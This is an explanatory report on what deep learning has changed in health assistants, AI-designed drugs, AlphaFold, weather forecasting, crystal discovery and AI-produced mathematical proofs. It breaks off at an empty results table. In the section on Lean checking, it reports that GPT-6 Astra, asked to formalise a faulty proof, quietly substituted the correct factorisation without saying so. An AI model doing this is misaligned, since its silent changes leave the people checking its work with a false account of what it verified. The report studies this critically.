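Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all announced health assistants in January 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health, and that ChatGPT Health was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Access to records could solve part of the problem that Bean and colleagues found, since users no longer have to remember every medicine and test result.

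In an early test, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised obvious ones such as stroke, but sometimes advised people with a serious complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. For this study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's sex and race to collect 960 responses. They made ChatGPT Health choose from fixed options, so it might have done better in a normal conversation with follow-up questions. Nobody has yet published a large randomised trial showing whether people who use such products become healthier.

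### Drugs designed with AI

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. Researchers first pick a protein that seems to drive the disease, then look for a molecule that attaches to it firmly without poisoning the patient. Deep learning helps with both steps. It can search genetic and laboratory data for promising proteins, propose new molecules, and predict which are worth making. Programs such as AlphaFold can also predict the protein's shape.

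This part of the work has become faster. Insilico Medicine, one of the best-known companies in the field, reports that 22 projects between 2021 and 2024 took an average of about 13 months to produce a molecule ready for the final laboratory and animal tests. It says this traditionally takes two and a half to four years. Both figures are the company's own, and the average excludes projects that never reached that stage.

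Trials in people take much longer. The averages in the table are from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), published by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association.

| Stage | Average length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: mainly safety, in small groups | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II: first evidence of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III: large comparison with placebo or existing treatment | 3.3 years | 58% |
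| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the success rates gives 7.9%, so about one drug in thirteen that enters trials reaches patients, after an average of ten and a half years. AI does little to shorten these stages, because designing a drug faster doesn't make a 12-month trial any shorter. Better choices at the start could reduce failures, which would probably be worth more than the time saved in design.

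*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate. If that rate held and nothing else changed, the overall chance of approval would rise from 7.9% to about 13%. In Phase II, four of ten had succeeded, but ten is too small a sample to tell whether this differs from the usual rate. This pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body, while choosing the right protein to target for a disease remains difficult.

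Insilico's rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI helped choose the protein to target as well as design the molecule. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported a Phase II trial with 71 patients in China in *Nature Medicine*. After 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients on the highest dose could breathe out had increased by an average of 98 millilitres, while it had fallen by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. However, the highest-dose group had only 18 people, the trial was mainly designed to test safety, and other promising lung drugs have failed in Phase III.

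Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed it, and Takeda later bought it. In December 2025 Takeda announced success in two Phase III trials with about 1,800 patients in total. After 16 weeks, more than half of those taking the drug had skin at least 90% clearer, and about 30% had completely clear skin. These results are strong evidence that the drug works, but AI's contribution is less clear. Schrödinger relied heavily on physics simulations of how molecules bind, using machine learning to support them, and scientists already knew that the protein the drug acts on was a good target.

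Other drug candidates have failed in trials, as drugs often do. BenevolentAI's eczema cream was safe in a Phase II trial in 2023 but did not relieve symptoms. In May 2025, Recursion, which uses machine learning to analyse images of cells, stopped work on its lead drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after early signs of improvement on brain scans did not last.

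## How large was the jump in protein structure prediction?

Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to work on a long-standing problem in basic biology, and drug designers now use it to predict the shapes of proteins. The 2020 version is probably the best candidate so far for a sudden jump in what deep learning can do. It was either two years or two centuries ahead of the trend, depending on which earlier years are used to calculate that trend.

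### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Myoglobin, for instance, can store oxygen in muscle because it folds around a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule. Laboratories can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA. Finding a single protein's shape by experiment can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Biologists have published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, while databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences.

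Since 1994, researchers who try to predict a protein's shape from its sequence have tested their methods every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Experimenters tell the organisers about structures that they have nearly solved or have not yet made public. Entrants receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental results. Nobody can train on the answers, so CASP is a cleaner test than Switchboard was for speech recognition.

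The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the experimental one and count the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and 92% within 8, the score is 68. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, a score of 50 means the overall fold is right, and the fine details are right only above 90. A score of 100 is practically impossible, because the experiments contain errors too. The score averages over the whole protein, so a prediction can score well and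 still be wrong in the small region where a drug would attach.

### Reading shapes from evolution

For a long time, researchers could reliably predict a protein's structure only by using another protein's known structure as a template, which required at least about a quarter of the two sequences to match. Without a template, programs searched for the shape with the lowest energy. This rarely worked because the energy formulas were crude and the number of possible shapes was astronomical, according to *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), an essay by couteiral, a researcher in the field.

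Researchers could get round this by comparing the slightly different versions of a protein found in different species. Suppose that positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein, with a large amino acid at one fitting against a small one at the other. A mutation that replaces the small one with a larger one could push the two apart, so the versions that survive often have a second mutation that makes its partner smaller. By lining up thousands of related sequences, researchers can find pairs of positions that tend to change together, a pattern called co-evolution, without knowing anything about the protein's shape. But if 12 touches 80 and 80 touches 145, then 12 and 145 will also seem linked, even if they don't touch. In the 2010s, several groups had success with statistical methods that separate direct links from indirect ones.

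These methods predicted a list of contacts (pairs of positions within about 8 ångströms of each other), and another program searched for a shape that fitted the list. Around 2016 Jinbo Xu's group began making the list more accurate with a deep network that considered all the pairs at once. In 2018 Xu moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances. Knowing that two positions are 15 ångströms apart narrows down the shape much more than knowing only that they aren't in contact.

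The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in CASP13 in 2018, also predicted distances. Its network gave a probability for every range of distances between each pair of positions. Xu's program kept only the likeliest range, but DeepMind used all the probabilities to give any proposed shape a score. In simplified form, the score is

$$V(x) = -\sum_{i<j} \log p_{ij}\big(d_{ij}(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the shape, $d_{ij}$ the distance between positions $i$ and $j$ in it, and $p_{ij}$ the network's probability for that distance. Shapes with improbable distances score high. DeepMind then lowered the score by gradient descent, as in training a network, except that each step moved parts of the protein instead of changing weights. The full version also corrected for distances that are common in all proteins and added some physics. AlQuraishi reports in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the team had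 tried more complex methods and discovered only halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

AlphaFold 2 uses a single network to predict atomic positions directly from the aligned sequences of related proteins. Earlier systems worked from summary statistics about pairs of positions in those sequences. The first half of the network uses attention, the mechanism from machine translation, to build a table of how each pair of positions is related. Information passes back and forth between this table and the sequences. The second half turns the result into coordinates. It starts by treating each amino acid as unconnected to its neighbours, so the chain can't get tangled on the way to its final shape. The network then repeats the whole calculation with its previous answer as an extra input.

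Engineers trained both halves together, so an error in the final positions led to adjustments throughout the network. Predicting positions also prevents contradictory distances. If atom A is 3 ångströms from atom B and B is 3 from atom C, then A can't be 10 from C, but a network that predicts each distance separately may still give those three distances.

Sosnick reports in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker* award that removing any one component made AlphaFold 2 only slightly worse, and that even removing templates had little effect. However, accuracy fell noticeably when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

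### The results from 2018 and 2020

AlQuraishi writes that scores for proteins without templates hardly changed for roughly ten years before 2012. Co-evolution methods began to help at CASP11 in 2014 and brought substantial gains at CASP12 in 2016.

Scores rose much further in the next two rounds. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, fit a line through the scores of the best prediction for each protein, ordered from easiest to hardest. In 2018 the line stayed above 60 even for the hardest proteins. In 2020 it started at about 95 and fell only to about 85. For about two thirds of the 96 targets in 2020, the best prediction scored above 90, which the organisers consider competitive with experiment.

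AlphaFold 2 was responsible for nearly all of this. Another group beat it on only four targets. Its median score was 92.4, and on some proteins it scored almost 90 where the next best group scored 20, no better than chance. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Two were for proteins measured by a technique often used for floppy molecules, and the other three were for parts of larger complexes, which AlphaFold 2 wasn't designed to model.

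Some of the remaining disagreement probably came from the experiments. One assessor examined 105 amino acids in regions where good predictions differed from the measured structure. He found that 64 of them were close to where neighbouring molecules touch in the crystal, so the crystal may have bent the protein.

The other groups improved too, and by 2020 they had overtaken the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi had expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, and he judged the 2020 runner-up to be roughly on course for that. So the jump came from one team, while the rest of the field stayed close to its trend.

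### How early was AlphaFold 2?

AI Impacts measures a jump by dividing the progress above the old trend by the old yearly rate of progress, so someone has to choose the old trend. AlQuraishi had supplied one before the event, in 2018, when he judged the first AlphaFold to be worth about 1.8 rounds of progress at the average pace of 2012 to 2016. A round takes two years, so the extra 0.8 of a round made it about 1.6 years early. He also said that if the faster trend continued, a mean score of about 85 might take two more rounds, until 2022, though he saw "no real reason" to assume the trend would continue.

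It took one round. AlphaFold 2 was therefore about two years early, even on a trend that already included its predecessor.

The table is based on the organisers' scores for the hardest proteins, taken as 60 in 2018 and 85 in 2020. The second row assumes that the trend AlQuraishi extended was 1.8 times as fast as the trend before it. The rates in the last two rows are invented examples of what he might mean by a "basically flat" decade.

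| Old trend | Points a year | Score expected in 2020 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated trend, reaching 85 in 2022 | 6.25 | 72.5 | 2 |
| Pace of 2012 to 2016 | 3.5 | 66.9 | 5 |
| Flat decade, if scores crept up slowly | 0.5 | 61.0 | 48 |
| Flat decade, if they barely moved | 0.1 | 60.2 | 248 |

With AI Impacts' cut-offs at ten and a hundred years of progress at the old rate, the same 25-point gain can count as no discontinuity, a moderate one or a large one, depending on how fast scores were rising before. If the old trend were perfectly flat, the gain would equal an infinite number of years of progress.

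The flat decade is the wrong baseline for a forecast made in 2018. Scores had been rising for several years by then, for reasons that specialists understood, and that rise was the best evidence available. But in 2010 forecasters had only the flat scores to go on. Anyone who extended that trend would have been badly wrong about 2020, and the scores contained no sign of the coming rise. The small number of years in the first row shows that close observers had some notice, but not that they would have had any a decade earlier.

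The scores aren't strictly comparable. AlQuraishi used one group's mean on proteins without templates, while the organisers' line uses the best prediction from any group, which raises it. The 60 is also a minimum, and the 85 comes from the end of a fitted line. These problems affect the last two rows but hardly affect the first two. The first two depend on when scores reached roughly 85, so a different starting score would give the same number of years. The organisers rated the 2020 targets as harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy targets don't explain the jump.

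The estimated size of the jump depends more on the choice of threshold. After the 2020 results, AlQuraishi wrote that he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. By that expectation, AlphaFold 2 was about eight years early, although he had never published it and may have remembered it imperfectly. Sosnick repeats an estimate that AlphaFold 2 was five or six years ahead of existing methods. All the estimates based on informed expectations are below ten years.

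That puts AlphaFold 2 at the upper end of the range for AlexNet, or somewhat beyond it. AlQuraishi thinks the comparison understates the advance, which he likens to having 2020's image recognition in 2012. He was also impressed that the predictions had become good enough to use in place of many experiments, which a measure in years doesn't capture.

### Why the problem suited deep learning

Sosnick lists three features that made the problem attractive to DeepMind. It involved a huge search, more than 100,000 known structures were available for training, and anyone could measure success by comparing a prediction with the real structure. Cheap DNA sequencing added millions of related sequences.

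AlphaFold 2's most expensive input was the archive of structures it was trained on. At $100,000 each, 130,000 structures would cost $13 billion. By couteiral's estimate, the computing for one training run would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices, though this leaves out salaries and failed attempts. Biologists had spent half a century producing this data and putting it in a public archive, and charts of prediction scores don't show most of that work.

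Medicine lacks several of these advantages. Hospital scans are usually private. It can take years to learn whether a diagnosis helped a patient, whereas researchers can check a predicted protein structure within a single CASP round.

### What biologists did with the predictions

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and a free database of hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021, and later expanded the database to more than 200 million. Researchers adopted AlphaFold 2 quickly, and by 2023 Sosnick was hearing colleagues say "I alphafolded it" almost every day. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who developed AlphaFold 2, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with an academic researcher.

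Hill and Stein found that experimenters kept solving structures the slow way at almost the same rate as before. Many now use a predicted structure as the starting point for interpreting their measurements, especially for proteins with no similar known structure to work from. Experimenters may not yet trust predictions enough to rely on them alone, or may prefer to continue the work they trained for.

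To measure AlphaFold's effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared two groups of proteins in a curated database of 570,000. AlphaFold's predictions added little for the 8% that already had an experimental structure, but gave biologists a first structure for the rest. Basic research on the second group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the first. This is fairly good evidence that missing structures had been holding some research back. Because the figure is relative, though, it could reflect scientists moving from one set of proteins to the other rather than doing more research overall.

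Hill and Stein found no such effect on early drug research. In the three years after the release, chemists did not noticeably increase their tests of potential drug molecules on proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is imprecise, and it misses tests that companies keep private. An effect may also take longer to appear, since biologists have to learn what a protein does before anyone tries to make a drug that acts on it.

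*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared people who used AlphaFold 2 with similar researchers who did not. The results given here come from seongokryu's summary in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*. Users added 45% to 49% more experimental structures to the public archive, but individual researchers published only 2.5% more papers. Patents cited papers linked to AlphaFold 2 about 37% more often. For clinical uses, the results for researchers and laboratories were not statistically significant. Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind but says it kept full control of the analysis.

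The figure of 45% to 49% is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's finding. If AlphaFold had caused a gain that big for many structural biologists, the total number of new structures should have risen noticeably. A likelier explanation is that productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold sooner. Hill and Stein cite separate research by Yu that found this pattern.

Protein designers probably benefited sooner. A design program can propose hundreds of new proteins in an afternoon, but making and testing them takes months. AlphaFold can predict which ones will fold as intended, so designers can discard many failures before making them. One researcher, couteiral, estimates that this raised the success rate about tenfold within months.

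### AlphaFold 3 and the plateau

Most proteins work with other molecules, which AlphaFold 2 did not model. Within days of its release, users found they could make it predict the structures of protein pairs by joining the two sequences with a long gap. DeepMind soon trained a version for this purpose, and CASP (2026) describes the 2022 round as another enormous jump, this time for protein complexes. In 2026 a collaboration between DeepMind, Nvidia and two research institutes added almost two million predicted complexes to the public database, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

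AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, extended prediction to DNA, RNA and drug molecules. Its final stage starts with randomly scattered atoms and moves them towards a plausible structure over many steps, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. DeepMind at first withheld the code and weights, then allowed limited non-commercial use. Within about a year, academic groups and start-ups built near-copies, including Boltz, Chai and Protenix. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* (2026) describes another, OpenFold. AlQuraishi co-founded it, and drug companies helped fund it because they did not want to depend on Google.

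These models are less dependable than AlphaFold 2 was on single proteins. couteiral describes a test on a protein that normally holds ATP, a small energy-carrying molecule, in a pocket. The researchers replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with the smallest one, removing the parts that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still placed ATP in the pocket, even when the researchers filled the pocket with bulky amino acids that left no room. The models had apparently learned where ATP usually sits but not what holds it there.

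couteiral concludes that progress has slowed because the models have nearly exhausted what co-evolution can tell them. A protein has relatives whose sequences hold clues to its shape, but a new drug molecule has none. The argument fits the pattern of failures well, and also AlphaFold 2's weakness on proteins with few relatives. It is less successful at explaining antibodies. They too lack a useful evolutionary record, yet four companies have recently reported designing new ones with success rates of up to 10% or slightly more. couteiral's answer is that designers change only a few loops of the antibody, which leaves far fewer shapes to search.

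More training data may improve predictions where evolutionary information doesn't help. *هوش مصنوعی با داده‌های محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش می‌دهد*, an article from the Iranian broadcaster IRIB, relays a report in *Nature* that drug companies trained a version of OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their private structures, and that it clearly outperformed models trained on public data. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, claims its newer system, IsoDDE, is about twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases. The company has published few details, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from a better model or from private data.

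Progress slowed partly because scores were already close to experimental accuracy, which made another 25-point gain impossible. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in the 2024 round entrants did not miss the fold of any protein domain, the compact units that make up larger proteins. The plateau that the organisers saw elsewhere in 2024 is more informative, because there was still plenty of room to improve. On RNA, deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and both failed badly when there was no similar known structure.

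The organisers made the 2026 round, CASP17, harder by asking experimenters for structures that AlphaFold 3 struggles with, so lower scores wouldn't necessarily mean worse methods. A team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and for immune complexes such as antibodies bound to their targets, according to Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026). The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best candidate. Xinhua gives only rankings, which don't show whether the plateau has ended.

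Researchers have also started applying general-purpose language models to proteins. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) claims that these models match or beat specialised programs on most of the tasks tested, but says that predicting a complete structure remains a clear weakness. Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, tested coding agents on this task. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and known structures, and much worse when they couldn't.

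## What has deep learning changed in weather forecasting, materials science and mathematics?

Like protein researchers, weather forecasters have a large archive for training models. They also find out within days whether a forecast was right. Learned models first beat the leading physics-based system, and a little over two years later one was producing official forecasts. In materials science, programs propose crystals much faster than chemists can make them, and the most famous claims from 2023 have held up poorly. Mathematics changed later and faster, and in autumn 2026 AI systems produced proofs of several famous open problems, including some that computers have checked but no person has read in full.

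### Two ways to make a ten-day forecast

A physics-based forecast starts with an estimate of the present weather around the globe. Forecasters make this estimate, called the analysis, by correcting a forecast from a few hours earlier with millions of observations from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations. The analysis gives the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. A supercomputer then uses the laws of fluid motion and heat to calculate how each value changes over the next few minutes, and repeats this until the forecast reaches day ten. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), long the leader in global forecasting, spaces its grid points about 9 kilometres apart. Many clouds are smaller than that, so scientists write approximate formulas for their effects.

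A learned forecast starts from the same kind of analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a model from Google DeepMind that takes the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the change over the next six hours:

$$\hat{X}_{t+6} = X_t + f(X_t, X_{t-6})$$

Here $X_t$ is the state of the atmosphere at hour $t$, which consists of 227 numbers for each of about a million places. The function $f$ is the network. The network then takes its own prediction as the current weather and repeats the step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Engineers trained the network on 39 years of past weather.

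Google's deep learning model GraphCast beat the best operational single forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, altitude and time ahead. It produces a forecast in less than a minute on one chip, while the physics-based forecast takes about an hour on a supercomputer. Google only had to train GraphCast once, which took about four weeks on 32 chips.

Forecasting networks are usually trained to minimise squared error, which favours vague forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, bringing winds of 30 metres per second, or to miss it, leaving winds of 10. A forecast of 20 is always wrong by 10, so its squared error is 100. A forecast of 30 has a squared error of either 0 or 400, which averages 200. Training therefore pushes the network towards 20, even though neither outcome would bring that wind speed. Several days ahead, such forecasts tend to look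 blurred and contain storms that are too weak.

*Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Price et al., 2024) describes GenCast, a DeepMind model that avoids this by producing many forecasts. Each starts from random noise, as in AlphaFold 3, and ends with a sharp storm in one place. The probability that the storm hits the town is the share of forecasts in which it does. GenCast beat ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts on 97% of 1,320 targets, and took eight minutes to produce each 15-day forecast.

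ECMWF made its own learned model, AIFS, an official service in February 2025. In July of that year, it added a version that produces many forecasts. By ECMWF's own figures, AIFS is up to 20% better than the physics-based model on some measures and uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast. ECMWF still runs the physics-based model alongside AIFS.

### Record heat and borrowed physics

Physics-based models remain useful partly because learned models are less dependable when the weather is more extreme than any in their training data. GraphCast did well on cyclone tracks and ordinary temperature extremes. But in *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and similar models. The learned models tended to underestimate record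 heat, and their errors were larger when the previous record was broken by a wider margin.

Sun and colleagues tested the cause more directly in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025). They removed all the strongest cyclones from a model's training data, then tested it on cyclones of that strength. The model underestimated how strong they would be. A physics-based model can also get an unprecedented storm wrong, but its equations don't depend on earlier examples of such storms.

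Learned models also depend on physics-based ones for their data. GraphCast was trained on a reanalysis, which ECMWF made by running a physics-based model over past decades and correcting it with old observations. Each new forecast also starts from an analysis, an estimate of current conditions produced by the same kind of system. A weather service can adapt a published model to its own analysis, as *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes, but it still has to produce that analysis. Deep learning has replaced the calculation that took the most computing in the forecast itself, but weather services still need the observing network and much of the older software.

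Forecasts that need little computing power could matter most in countries without supercomputers. In 2025 India's government sent about 38 million farmers monsoon forecasts based partly on learned models. That is large-scale adoption, but it is little evidence of whether the farmers' harvests improved.

### 2.2 million crystals

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms, and new ones could make better batteries or solar cells. Chemists first want to know whether a proposed crystal would be stable or would tend to break down into other materials. The usual test compares its energy with the lowest energy of any mixture of known materials containing the same atoms:

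$$\Delta E = E_{\text{crystal}} - E_{\text{best mixture}}$$

A negative value means the crystal is stable, at least in a calculation that assumes a temperature of absolute zero.

*Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes GNoME, a DeepMind system built around this test. GNoME proposed candidate crystals, for instance by swapping elements in known ones, and estimated their energies with a neural network. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation then checked the promising candidates, and the results became new training data. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials, but many failed the test when compared with one another. For example, a crystal with an energy of −2.00 units passes if the lowest-energy known mixture is at −1.95, but a newly predicted alternative at −2.03 would rule it out. About 381,000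 remained stable, while earlier databases held about 48,000 stable crystals.

DeepMind called this nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Taken literally, that would be one of the largest discontinuities on record by AI Impacts' measure. But the count only measures progress if a predicted crystal is about as valuable as one a chemist has made, and the chemists who examined the list doubted this. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes them impractical for uses such as batteries.

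A linked paper seemed to answer the objection that nobody had made these materials. *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (2023), by Szymanski and colleagues in Berkeley, describes a robotic laboratory that mixed powders, heated them, examined the product with X-rays and changed the recipe if it had failed. The team chose its targets from a public database and checked them against DeepMind's calculations. The laboratory reportedly made 41 of 58 new materials in 17 days.

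In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues reviewed the X-ray evidence and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. The most common problem was disorder. The calculations assumed that two similar metals would each occupy their own positions in the crystal, but in practice they often mix at random. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. The laboratory's leader conceded that a person could have interpreted the X-ray patterns better, but maintained that the work had shown what a robotic laboratory could do.

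GNoME was good at predicting calculated energies, and its list may save chemists some searching. But designing a crystal, like designing a drug, is only the first stage, and AI did little to speed up the later ones.

### How a computer checks a proof

Checking results is much easier in mathematics, because a proof can be written so that a computer can verify every step. The most popular language for this is Lean, which Microsoft began developing in the early 2010s to check software. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks proofs using basic logical rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

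Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number $a$ is even if some whole number $r$ satisfies $a = r + r$. The author of the proof has to supply such a number for $a + b$. Given $a = r + r$ and $b = s + s$, the right choice is $r + s$, and the author then shows by rearranging that

$$(r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s)$$

The kernel checks that each rearrangement follows from a rule already proved. If the author supplies $r \times s$ instead, no valid rearrangement exists, so the kernel rejects the proof. Lean suits AI so well because the kernel applies the same check whether the author is a professor or a language model that makes things up.

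People still have to check that Lean has proved the right thing. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: whether the formal statement matches the original problem, whether the code runs, whether it proves the statement without extra assumptions or altered definitions, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The first needs someone who understands the problem. Computers can answer the other three fairly reliably, partly by running the proof through kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages.

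A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof of a true theorem, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The faulty proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x = 0$, where the true value is 1. The model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without saying so, and Lean accepted the result.

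### From school problems to research

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded its answers. Google DeepMind got the same score from official graders, a year after its more specialised system had solved four problems.

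Olympiad problems have known answers, unlike research problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing solutions. A website had listed the problems as open only because its owner didn't know of the solutions.

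A real result came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved another conjecture of Erdős, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Four months later, OpenAI announced a much bigger result.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe moving fluids, and weather models use versions of them. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

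where $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity (the fluid's stickiness) and $f$ any outside force, such as stirring. The term $(u \cdot \nabla)u$ represents the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate swirls, while the viscosity term smooths them out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can ever concentrate so much that its speed becomes infinite. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

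On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the answer is yes, and gave a written proof and a Lean proof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. The proof uses an outside force, which the prize rules allow. Three days later the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled", though its review would be slow.

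Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

Bastounis and colleagues then compared the two versions and found that they don't match. In one step, the written proof bounds a function's first $m$ derivatives using $m + 4$ derivatives of another function, while the Lean proof uses $m + 5$. Elsewhere the two reach different bounds by different arguments. The researchers say the Lean check therefore can't show that the written proof is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem therefore has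 strong support, but any particular step in the paper needs checking before anyone builds on it.

### 722 manuscripts, then the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. This release is arguably more significant than the Navier–Stokes proof because it suggests that research results no longer need a huge budget.

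However, OpenAI chose which results to publish and did not release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat claims about single agents as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work. Many, but not all, of the proofs have a Lean version. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of the proofs without one could contain mistakes.

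One of the October results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of exactly one half. The function controls how evenly prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. Ignoring smaller factors, the weaker version limits the error in the standard estimate of that number to about $10^{21}$, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about $10^{12}$. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof combines many ideas that people had already toyed with.

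On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The statement they checked was already in Lean's library and came from a project independent of Anthropic, which Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The theorem is therefore almost certainly true, although nobody yet understands the whole proof.

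The table gives the standing of the main results in early December 2026.

| Result | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|
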